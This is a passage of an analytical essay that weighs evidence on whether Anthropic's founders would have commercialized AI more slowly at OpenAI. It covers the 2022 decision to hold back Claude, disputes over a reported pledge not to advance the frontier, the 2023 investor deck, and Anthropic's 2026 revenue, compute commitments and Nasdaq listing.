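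An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". The remark is a jab from a rival, but it states the same-path hypothesis fairly. It also suggests that OpenAI, too, regards releases as part of what the two sides disagreed about.

The founders probably wanted OpenAI to sell GPT-3 somewhat later and under tighter control than it did. The evidence is stronger for tighter control than for a long delay, and there is hardly any evidence that they wanted OpenAI not to sell it at all.

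### What scaling did regardless

The founders' research brought the sale of GPT-3 closer, whatever they wanted for the model. Brown and Dario Amodei wrote the scaling laws paper of January 2020 with Kaplan and McCandlish, who led it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei compared model size, data and computing power to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. If you add more of only one, the reaction soon runs out of the others and stops, but if you increase all three together, it keeps going. The paper covered only language, but later in 2020 the researchers found the same pattern in models of images, video and mathematics.

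This regularity was scientifically interesting, and it also gave anyone with money to invest a reason to expect a larger model to be better. That made spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run look much less risky. The founders and their coauthors published the finding, so OpenAI's competitors could read it too.

GPT-3 then showed that the forecast held at a much larger scale. Connor Leahy, a researcher who was trying to reproduce the model, told Shevlane that people in the field had widely thought scaling was silly, and that this had usefully slowed things down until OpenAI "just torched all of that". In Hao's more measured account, because of GPT-3, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, put more resources into large language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses to do the same, but most of the bosses weren't interested until ChatGPT came out.

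The founders can't take all the blame or credit for this. Amodei says he got the idea from Sutskever and from Alec Radford, who built the first GPT. Both stayed at OpenAI when he left. OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without the founders, though probably later, since Amodei insisted on using the whole Microsoft cluster when colleagues wanted to go step by step.

That insistence also made it harder to hold the model back. Training fast and releasing slowly works only if somebody pays for the training in the meantime. At OpenAI that was largely Microsoft, and a product was an obvious way to show Microsoft that its money was well spent. Hao lists the scaling laws among several projects that began as safety work and later made OpenAI a commercial success. Another was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the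 model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Amodei had helped develop the method to make models safer. It also made them much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI kept using it after he left.

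## The Claude model held back in 2022, and how that restraint ended

In 2022, about a year and a half after leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders had the first version of Claude, a strong model that could already hold a conversation. They chose to keep it inside the company rather than sell it until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

*Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's strategy statement of March 8, 2023, says that the company trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to prioritize safety research with it over a public release. It adds that Anthropic had since begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic opened Claude to the public later that month.

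Dario Amodei gave a more dramatic account in February 2026, on Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. In his account, the race began anyway when another company released a chatbot, and Anthropic then felt free to join it. He thought the world had probably "gained a few months". But he called the wait "very commercially expensive", and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

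### Why the decision matters so much

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in the summer of 2022 is the strongest evidence for the slower hypothesis, because the founders were running their own company and the public had no comparable chatbot. The rest of the record is weaker evidence, mainly because the founders weren't in charge when OpenAI sold GPT-3 and had a rival to catch up with when they sold Claude in 2023.

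They could also afford to keep Claude inside the company. Anthropic had raised $580 million by April 2022, including $500 million from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, according to PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article on Anthropic.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown, discussed the delay in a paper on costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if he doesn't follow through. They thought that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board, so this praise came from outside Anthropic's own circle.

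The general public heard little about the 2022 delay until it was over. The first model that Anthropic publicly called too risky to release was Claude Mythos, four years later, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. The secrecy made the delay a poor signal to the public but better evidence of what the founders wanted, since they weren't doing it for public applause. Amodei was describing his cautious approach to investors in private, though, and it may have helped him win some of them over.

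### Could Anthropic have launched in 2022?

If Anthropic couldn't have sold Claude in 2022, it gave up nothing by waiting. Co-founder Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, discussed the delay in a 2025 interview with Y Combinator, a startup investor. According to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-made summary of the interview, Anthropic built its first product in mid-2022, a version of Claude that worked inside Slack, the workplace chat program. The company held it back partly because it was unsure how the product would affect society, and partly because its infrastructure for serving the model was underdeveloped.

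A chatbot uses computing power for each answer, so a popular one needs many chips in addition to those used to train it. Anthropic had only about 50 people at the time and would have struggled to run anything as popular as ChatGPT became.

On February 3, 2023, Google Cloud announced that it planned to build large clusters of chips on which Anthropic would train and deploy its systems. *Complex forecast topic*, a Substack post about Anthropic's finances, quotes the press release. Claude opened to the public a month later. That timing is consistent with a lack of chips having delayed the release, but also with Anthropic having decided to sell after seeing ChatGPT and then looked for chips. Google can hardly have built large new clusters in a month, so Anthropic probably launched without them.

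Anthropic managed this by limiting access, and it could have done the same in 2022. Brown and Amodei had watched OpenAI sell access to GPT-3 through a waiting list, so they knew a company could start with a few customers. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* records that select partners and researchers got access to Claude in late 2022, which suggests Anthropic had enough capacity for a small launch. That early access also means the restraint wasn't total. If those partners got Claude before November 30, Anthropic was already moving toward a release when ChatGPT appeared.

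PrivacyTools also mentions a need for further safety testing inside the company. That would support a milder form of the slower hypothesis. A company that tests every model for a few extra months will always have a finished model it isn't selling, even if it has no objection to commerce.

Weak infrastructure makes the delay less informative about what the founders wanted, because it could also have stopped founders who were eager to sell. In the earlier illustration, reluctant founders had a 0.5 chance of holding back a finished model and eager ones had a 0.1 chance, a likelihood ratio of 5. If trouble serving the model raised these chances to 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio would fall to 2. Assuming even prior odds that the founders wanted to wait, the delay would then raise that probability to 67% rather than 83%.

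### What the founders thought they were giving up

Amodei had the benefit of hindsight when he called the delay expensive. In 2022 hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be, not even the people who launched ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report from February 2023 in which Greg Brockman said nobody at OpenAI was "that enamored" of it. Altman introduced it as an early demo. According to Brown, Anthropic didn't see clear demand for its own products until Claude 3.5 came out in 2024.

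If the founders thought they were giving up a modest business, their decision doesn't show that they would have given up a huge one.

On the other hand, if Amodei's explanation is true and the founders held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race, they must have expected it to impress at least the other AI companies. But a model could impress other companies without winning over the public. GPT-3 had impressed researchers in 2020, and it was still a fairly small business when the founders left. They probably expected to lose some attention and investment, and perhaps some customers, by holding Claude back. They are much less likely to have foreseen losing the lead in a consumer market that didn't exist yet.

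Amodei had expressed the general idea behind his explanation before ChatGPT's success, which makes it less likely that he came up with it afterward as a flattering reason for being late. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 4, 2022), he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", or trying to build models much bigger than other organizations were building. He also didn't want to ramp up excitement about giant models. He said Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

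However, he wasn't talking about a decision on Claude, and a quiet release to a few businesses might not have counted as racing ahead. The 2023 strategy statement comes closer. In it, Anthropic said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and generally didn't publish research that would speed up AI progress. It also warned that rapid progress might trigger competitive races. Amodei later gave the fear of a race as the reason for keeping Claude inside the company, but the statement didn't directly give that reason.

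Daniela Amodei's comments on the 2022 podcast also fit a more ordinary explanation. She said that Anthropic was pursuing its mission primarily through research, and that "down the road" this could also include deployments. Perhaps the founders carried on with the research they had planned and never got around to a launch, rather than deciding against one. That would still suggest that they were in no hurry to sell, but sticking to a research plan takes less resolve than refusing to launch a finished product when customers are waiting.

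### How many months the delay lasted

Anthropic kept Claude inside the company for roughly a year after training it, but restraint explains only part of the delay. By Amodei's account, the reason for waiting disappeared when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Anthropic still took about three and a half months to release Claude to the public, presumably because it needed time to prepare.

If preparing a launch would have taken just as long earlier in 2022, the length of the delay depends on when Anthropic could first have decided to launch. This table shows three possible dates for that decision.

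| Anthropic decides to launch | Claude opens to the public | Compared with ChatGPT | Compared with the actual launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2022 | Mid-August 2022 | 3.5 months earlier | 7 months earlier |
| Early July 2022 | Mid-October 2022 | 1.5 months earlier | 5 months earlier |
| Early September 2022 | Mid-December 2022 | 2 weeks later | 3 months earlier |

The middle row fits Brown's account best, since the Slack version existed in mid-2022. On that estimate, Anthropic gave up about five months of sales but delayed the public's access to this kind of chatbot by only six weeks. Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months therefore seems slightly overstated, unless Anthropic could have been ready by late spring. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic might have prepared more slowly without a rival, or more quickly if it had already begun working with partners.

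### Whether news of Claude hurried ChatGPT

The world gained even less time if OpenAI knew about Claude. On LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, some people discussing Anthropic's strategy statement gave the company credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, since a release could have brought it a lot of investment and publicity. Another commenter replied that news of what Claude could do had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and was very impressed. The commenter gave this only about a 30% chance, because there were many other possible explanations.

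Later reporting makes it more likely that Anthropic influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The account relies on four people familiar with the matter.

The Forbes report that Willison quotes gives different reasons. OpenAI had shelved its chatbot that fall to work on tools for particular fields, and returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. The two accounts are compatible. Nobody could have built ChatGPT from scratch in two weeks, so OpenAI must already have had most of it. News of a rival could have given Altman a reason to release the chatbot quickly, even if he would have released it eventually.

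If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they wouldn't have started Anthropic, and Altman wouldn't have heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot. ChatGPT might then have come out later even if the founders had never asked for a delay, or had asked and been refused.

That possibility makes the slower hypothesis somewhat more likely than if everything depended on the founders' arguments. It probably doesn't add a long delay, though. OpenAI's other products would still have disappointed its staff, and Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA. Another reason to launch could easily have arisen within a few months.

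### The reported policy of staying second

Several people came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the restraint was a lasting policy. One was Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who had a long talk with him in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but give outsiders access only to "second-best models". It would wait for another company to release something better before catching up. That way it would stay relevant without fueling a race.

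Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, also believed that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has since reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, believed the same.

The policy Gwern described closely resembles what Karen Hao reports Amodei wanted at OpenAI, which was to train models quickly and release them later. If both accounts are right, he held much the same view at two companies about three years apart. This is good evidence that his wishes in 2022 are a fair guide to his wishes in 2020. Its main weakness is that Gwern published his recollection long after the conversation, when people were already arguing about whether Anthropic had broken its word.

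Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude matched the policy. Claude 2, released in July 2023, could take in longer texts than most models but was still substantially weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. But we would see the same result if Anthropic had tried its hardest to beat GPT-4 and failed. The gap is evidence of restraint only if Anthropic could have beaten GPT-4, and its plans from that spring suggest it lacked the money.

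### The 2023 investor deck

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained slides from Anthropic's pitch to investors. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reprints part of TechCrunch's report. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen major industries. It planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day.

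Anthropic also told investors in the deck that such models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. It believed that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

Some critics thought Amodei couldn't have been honest with everyone. If he promised investors a lead that nobody could close and promised Moskovitz to avoid any meaningful lead, one of those promises was false. Others saw no direct contradiction, because Anthropic could have trained the best model in the world and waited to release it. Rivals would also have improved over the 18 months, so a model ten times better than those of April 2023 might only have kept up with them.

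The second reading is possible, but it is hard to imagine investors paying billions of dollars for the best model in the world if Anthropic planned to let other companies sell theirs first. The deck makes much more sense if Anthropic's leaders had decided by the spring of 2023 to compete for the lead, or were at least willing to let investors think so.

ChatGPT is the obvious reason for such a change, but Anthropic had also lost the backer behind most of its latest funding. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT and showed that the public wanted chatbots. From the timing alone, we can't tell how much of the change was due to competition and how much to the need for new funding. The founders would have faced both pressures at OpenAI too, though with Microsoft as the main backer.

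### Claude 3 and the dispute over a promise

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024. It announced the largest, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and better than its peers on most common tests. People who had heard about Moskovitz's understanding were angry, and were still arguing about it in April in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*.

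An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2023 replied that he had talked regularly with many of the company's senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them make such a promise. He thought it was an "honest miscommunication" that had grown as people repeated it. He wrote that staff had talked about thinking carefully about when to release models, but as general strategy, not as a commitment. A critic answered that another employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. The first employee had seen that person's statement and thought the critic had misread it.

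In judging what the founders wanted, whether they intended to stay behind the frontier matters more than whether they promised to, and the employee largely conceded in the reply that they had some such intention. Someone can sincerely plan to stay behind without promising to do so forever. Another participant thought that no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could have kept such a promise for long anyway. If that is right, the plan's failure shows how strong the pressure was, but is little evidence of whether the founders meant it.

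People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier at all. Anthropic's defenders pointed out that, apart from a test of graduate-level reasoning, it did only slightly better on the standard tests than the year-old GPT-4, and worse than a newer version of GPT-4. In *Was releasing Claude-3 net negative*, a discussion from the month of the launch, one writer argued that because Claude 3 wasn't very far ahead, it put less pressure on OpenAI to do anything drastic. On this view, Anthropic was still roughly following its policy, and only its advertising broke with it. Critics answered that nobody can hold a company to its commitments if its announcements don't count as evidence. That is a fair point about accountability, but a company's boast is poor evidence of how much its model changed the race.

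Samin goes further, arguing that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and prospective employees the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier, then pushed it without admitting that anything had changed. If the policy changed because circumstances did, he thinks they should at least have said so. The founders had a similar complaint about Altman's honesty.

If Samin is right that Amodei misled people, that also weakens the case for restraint, because much of what we know about the founders' motives in 2022 comes from Amodei. If he told cautious investors what they wanted to hear, he might also have exaggerated his reasons for holding back Claude. But evidence of the delay itself doesn't depend on his word alone, since Brown also described it and gave a reason less flattering to the company.

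By 2024 Anthropic was describing its restraint differently. The employee who answered the critics wrote that its strategy now centered on its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic would train and release stronger models only if it had adequate safety measures for them. Its restraint now depended on its own safeguards rather than on what rivals had released, so it could take the lead if those safeguards were good enough. This fits the different-terms hypothesis better than the slower one.

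The founders' restraint in 2022 therefore supports only a limited version of the slower hypothesis. They kept a usable model to themselves for some months when no comparable chatbot was on the market, probably in part because they really feared starting a race. They were selling it less than four months after a rival launched. Nothing in the episode suggests that they would have held ChatGPT back for years. If they had behaved the same way at OpenAI and their view had prevailed, ChatGPT might have come out in the spring or summer of 2023, or sooner if another company had released a chatbot first.

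## How fast Anthropic's business grew, and why its founders said they needed it

When Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, it limited access to the API and had no consumer product. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.24 billion, about thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Much of that growth depended on customers' decisions, and only the decisions of Anthropic's leaders can show what those leaders wanted. This limits the growth as evidence that the founders would have run OpenAI much as others did, though people who hold that view will probably cite it first.

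### From limited access to the Nasdaq

Anthropic added products quickly. In July 2023 it put a free Claude chatbot on the web, and in September it began selling a subscription for $20 a month, the price OpenAI already charged for ChatGPT. It added a plan for teams in May 2024 and one for large organizations that September. In February 2025 it previewed Claude Code, a program that reads a software project, edits the files and runs commands to check the result.

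Anthropic also sells Claude through other companies. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it offers Claude to customers of its cloud business, which rents out computing power. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' marketplaces, although they also compete with it for users. Anthropic buys computing power from them and owes them at least $269 billion for it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

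Until Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on run rates, which scale revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. These are the main ones for 2025 and 2026. The May figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the others come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI.

- Start of 2025: $1 billion
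- End of 2025: $9 billion
- End of March 2026: more than $27 billion
- May 2026: $47 billion
- End of July 2026: $65 billion

A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue that year was $4.6 billion, up from $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this was about fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier.

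Growth then slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion, after rising 144 percent in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is $68 billion at an annual rate, barely above the run rate for July, so sales probably grew slowly in August and September.

Investors put in more money each time Anthropic asked: $3.5 billion in March 2025, $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion that May. After the May round, investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's $852 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. When Anthropic listed on November 19, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set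 in June. Anthropic raised a further $26 billion by selling shares privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### OpenAI at the same age

The table compares the two companies by time since each opened its API, which was June 2020 for OpenAI and March 2023 for Anthropic. OpenAI charged nothing for the first few months, so its count starts slightly early. OpenAI's revenue figures and run rates come from You and Bye.

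| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First consumer chatbot | 2 years 6 months (November 2022) | 4 months (July 2023) |
| First consumer subscription | 2 years 8 months (February 2023) | 6 months (September 2023) |
| First plan for large organizations | 3 years 3 months (August 2023) | 1 year 6 months (September 2024) |
| Revenue in first full calendar year | At most tens of millions of dollars (2021) | $386 million (2024) |
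| Revenue in second full calendar year | At most tens of millions of dollars (2022) | $4.6 billion (2025) |
| Run rate of $1 billion | About 3 years (2023) | 1 year 10 months (start of 2025) |
| Run rate above $40 billion | 6 years 2 months (August 2026) | 3 years 2 months or less (by May 2026) |
| Capital raised after 3 years 7 months | About $13 billion, mostly promised by Microsoft | About $141 billion |

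By this measure Anthropic commercialized far faster than OpenAI, but it also started in an easier market. In 2020 hardly any business had a budget for language models, and OpenAI had to find out what people would pay for. By March 2023 ChatGPT had already shown Anthropic's founders that the public wanted a chatbot and that some people would pay $20 a month for one.

Measured from November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was slower than OpenAI at each of three launches, even though it looks three or four times as fast in the table. It released a chatbot about seven months after OpenAI did, a subscription seven months after, and a plan for large organizations a year after.

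OpenAI's history also shows that revenue may depend little on what executives want. You and Bye describe GPT-3 as a niche product. Far more people wanted ChatGPT, and after its release OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, reaching an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company before and after this growth, and nothing suggests that their eagerness to sell grew as much as revenue did.

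Market growth also explains much of Anthropic's more recent growth. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the end of 2025 and $105 billion the following August, a 3.5-fold increase. Anthropic's own run rate grew about 7.2 times, from $9 billion to $65 billion. It would have grown 3.5 times if it had only kept its share of the two companies' sales. The remaining factor of about two came from raising that share from 30 to 62 percent.

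That calculation understates Anthropic's role in one way, because the company helped enlarge the market. One explanation You and Bye offer for the surge is that coding agents, programs like Claude Code that do programming work on their own, became good enough around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic also kept growing about tenfold a year for longer than OpenAI did. Its revenue rose more than ninefold in 2024 and nearly twelvefold in 2025, while OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold in the year after its big jump. An existing market made this possible, but many other companies had the same market and achieved much less.

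The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion in a version that investors wanted for comparison with Anthropic. By the investors' version, the two companies were roughly level in the fall of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) dates Anthropic's lead to the second quarter, but some of that lead may come from the difference in accounting.

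### What Anthropic's leaders chose

Anthropic's leaders decided how hard to sell Claude, what to charge, how much computing capacity to order and when to raise money. Those decisions are much better evidence that Anthropic chose to commercialize than its revenue is.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice rather than hold demand down. This computing cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. The purchase and $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Over the same months, price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may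 have forced those cuts, and some of the expensive computing may have gone into training. Still, people who were only putting up with high demand would probably not have paid extra for capacity while cutting prices.

Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the $3.15 billion it spent on personnel. Some of the sales, marketing and partnerships spending was probably the cut that Amazon, Google and Microsoft take on sales through their clouds, rather than the cost of a sales campaign. Anthropic records the full price of those sales as revenue, so it has to book the cut as a cost somewhere, and "partnerships" is the most likely place. Anthropic chose to sell through the clouds, but this part of its spending would then rise automatically with sales, without a new decision to spend more.

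The computing contracts are far larger. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven of them worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that amount even if it never uses the capacity. A single equipment lease costs about $125 billion over five years. The amended prospectus put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need about thirteen years to take in that much revenue.

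Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than it has. Four-fifths of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used Claude, and many of them can leave whenever they like. Leaders who wanted the option of selling less in a few years would avoid fixed costs like these. But the same chips can train models, and the founders wanted to train very large ones before they started the company. The contracts are clear evidence that the founders want scale, but less direct evidence that they want customers, who may simply be the way to pay for it.

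Going public was also a choice, since Anthropic wasn't short of money. When Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft prospectus in June, it said this gave it "the option to go public". Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of the company, calculates in his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. OpenAI also filed preliminary papers in June, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its listing, so a leading AI company could evidently wait.

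However, $131 billion is only about 15 percent of what Anthropic had committed to spend. Its leaders had signed contracts that would eventually require much more money, from shareholders or from customers.

These decisions make it hard to argue that Anthropic grew large by accident. They are less useful for judging what the founders wanted in 2020, because most date from 2025 and 2026, when the company had thousands of employees and a fierce rival. The decisions of 2023 are closer to 2020 and more modest, but Anthropic still moved quickly. Within about six months of opening its API, it had a chatbot, a subscription and an agreement with Amazon. It had just lost its largest backer, FTX, and ChatGPT was already a success, so even founders with little interest in business had reasons to hurry.

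Dario Amodei may have learned to care about revenue only while running Anthropic. In December 2025 he told Fortune that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, since revenue is income and a data center is a cost. He listed this among the "things I've had to learn about business", along with the idea that making money is better than losing it. He was plainly half joking, but if he did learn this at Anthropic, his enthusiasm in 2025 is a poor guide to what he would have pressed for at OpenAI five years earlier.

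### Why the founders said they needed the money

The founders' case for selling begins with safety research. In *Core views on AI safety*, its strategy statement of March 2023, Anthropic said it existed mainly because somebody has to do safety research on frontier models. It argued that some of the worst dangers might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. In one, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which is no use if the model is too weak to see the faults in its answers. Researchers who have only small models can't study such methods properly, and may draw conclusions about safety that stop being true as models grow.

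Frontier models are expensive, and their cost keeps rising. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the $500 million that FTX invested in 2022 would have lasted ten days. Much of this computing serves customers, so a laboratory that sold nothing would need less, but probably still billions of dollars a year. No charity has ever supported a research laboratory on that scale. Governments might, but none had offered to. The remaining sources of money are customers and investors who expect the laboratory to have customers.

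Put this way, the argument is quite strong. Someone can accept it and still wish that nobody sold frontier models, because the argument is only that careful researchers will have no such models to study unless their employer can pay for them. Its first step is the weakest, because outside researchers do useful work on models that other companies have trained, and a laboratory could study last year's best model at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic answered in 2023 that safety-minded researchers who always work far behind the frontier would miss the most important problems.

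The argument also applied to OpenAI in 2020. Anthropic's future founders had already forecast that scaling would continue to models costing a billion dollars or more, and OpenAI said it launched its API partly to fund research. If the founders already believed what they wrote in 2023, they should have supported selling GPT-3. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that allotted a quarter of the ideal company to the market, which suggests that he believed some of the argument then.

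But a company that needs capital only has to have it by the time it trains its next expensive model. OpenAI had $1 billion from Microsoft, though part of it came as computing credit, and it didn't train GPT-4 until 2022. It could have kept GPT-3 to itself for another year if Microsoft had been patient. The founders later did much the same thing at Anthropic, holding Claude back while investors funded the company and starting to sell it in the spring after FTX collapsed. Their behavior fits people who sell when they need to, and such people would also have sold GPT-3 at OpenAI, though possibly somewhat later than OpenAI did.

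It also doesn't determine whom a company sells to. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Evidently a company can fund frontier models largely with revenue from business customers, so OpenAI under the founders might have tried to finance itself through the API and never felt it needed a free chatbot. That might not have worked in 2021. GPT-3 had brought in tens of millions of dollars a year at most, and many of the businesses that now pay for Claude presumably became interested in language models because of ChatGPT.

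### The race to the top

The founders also claim that Anthropic's success makes other companies more careful, which they call a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic wants to prove that caution and good business are compatible, so that its rivals will try to outdo it on safety. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei described this as "a middle way". He wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

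Commercial success matters to this argument because rivals have little reason to imitate a failing company. A large laboratory can ignore a strict safety policy published by a small one, but if the small one is winning customers and hiring the best researchers, its competitors may start to wonder whether the policy helps.

There is some evidence that this happened. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. However, *Two Anthropics*, a skeptical essay about the company, points out that large laboratories facing similar pressure from regulators might have arrived at similar policies independently, which would also fit the order of publication.

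The essay also argues that the race to the top gets harder as Anthropic succeeds. Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to raise its rivals' standards, but the more contracts it wins from them, the less they want to copy it. This seems only partly right, because companies often copy successful competitors, even ones they dislike. It matters more what rivals think made Anthropic successful. They will do more safety work if businesses buy Claude because they trust Anthropic's safety work, but if businesses buy it because it writes good software, the obvious response is to build a better coding agent, and Anthropic's success will mostly have sped up the race. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since You and Bye emphasize coding agents as a driver of growth.

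Some people who once regarded Anthropic as an ally now think it does more harm than good. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions and didn't claim to have counted them. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters against the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones. Anthropic hopes to set the standard for safety, and it has a problem if safety specialists don't want other companies to follow it.

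### Whether the argument has a limit

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of AI safety research programs and a critic of Anthropic, has replied that this kind of reasoning justifies any amount of acceleration. The same argument applies again each year. Safety researchers need a frontier model, so the company sells enough to pay for one. Its sales attract investors to the whole industry and alarm its rivals, who train better models. The next frontier model is more expensive, so the company needs a larger business. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and had commitments of nearly $900 billion five years later. The need for capital would not have given its leaders a reason to stop at any point in between.

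Anthropic's defenders answer that rivals would have built these models anyway, so the company speeds up the race only a little while making it a good deal safer. They also say that the safeguards required by the Responsible Scaling Policy set a limit on this reasoning. Amodei made a similar promise at the listing, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, whatever the commercial or political pressure.

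The first answer, that the race would go on without Anthropic, was more reasonable in 2023, when the company had a small share of the market, than it is now. By August 2026 Anthropic accounted for more than three-fifths of the combined run rate of the two largest sellers, and its rivals could use the same excuse about Anthropic.

The second answer depends on whether Anthropic keeps to the limit when doing so hurts the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He says it also describes a plan to use AI to improve AI and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. He thinks the company is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would mean the prospectus makes it look more commercial than it is. That is possible,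 since companies tend to reassure investors in a prospectus. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will fall and investors will press it to change course. Each of the seven co-founders owned a stake worth more than $20 billion after the listing.

Ellen's objection matters here even to someone who thinks Anthropic has done more good than harm. If the founders' reasoning has no limit, people who believed it in 2020 could have accepted every commercial step OpenAI later took, including ChatGPT, as necessary to stay at the frontier. That would support the same-path hypothesis. If safeguards do limit the reasoning, the different-terms hypothesis fits better, because the founders would have sold whenever they thought the safeguards were good enough.

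Their main excuse for speed was also much weaker at OpenAI in 2020, because nobody else was selling anything like GPT-3. The founders could have argued that OpenAI needed money for its next model, but not that a rival was about to take its customers.

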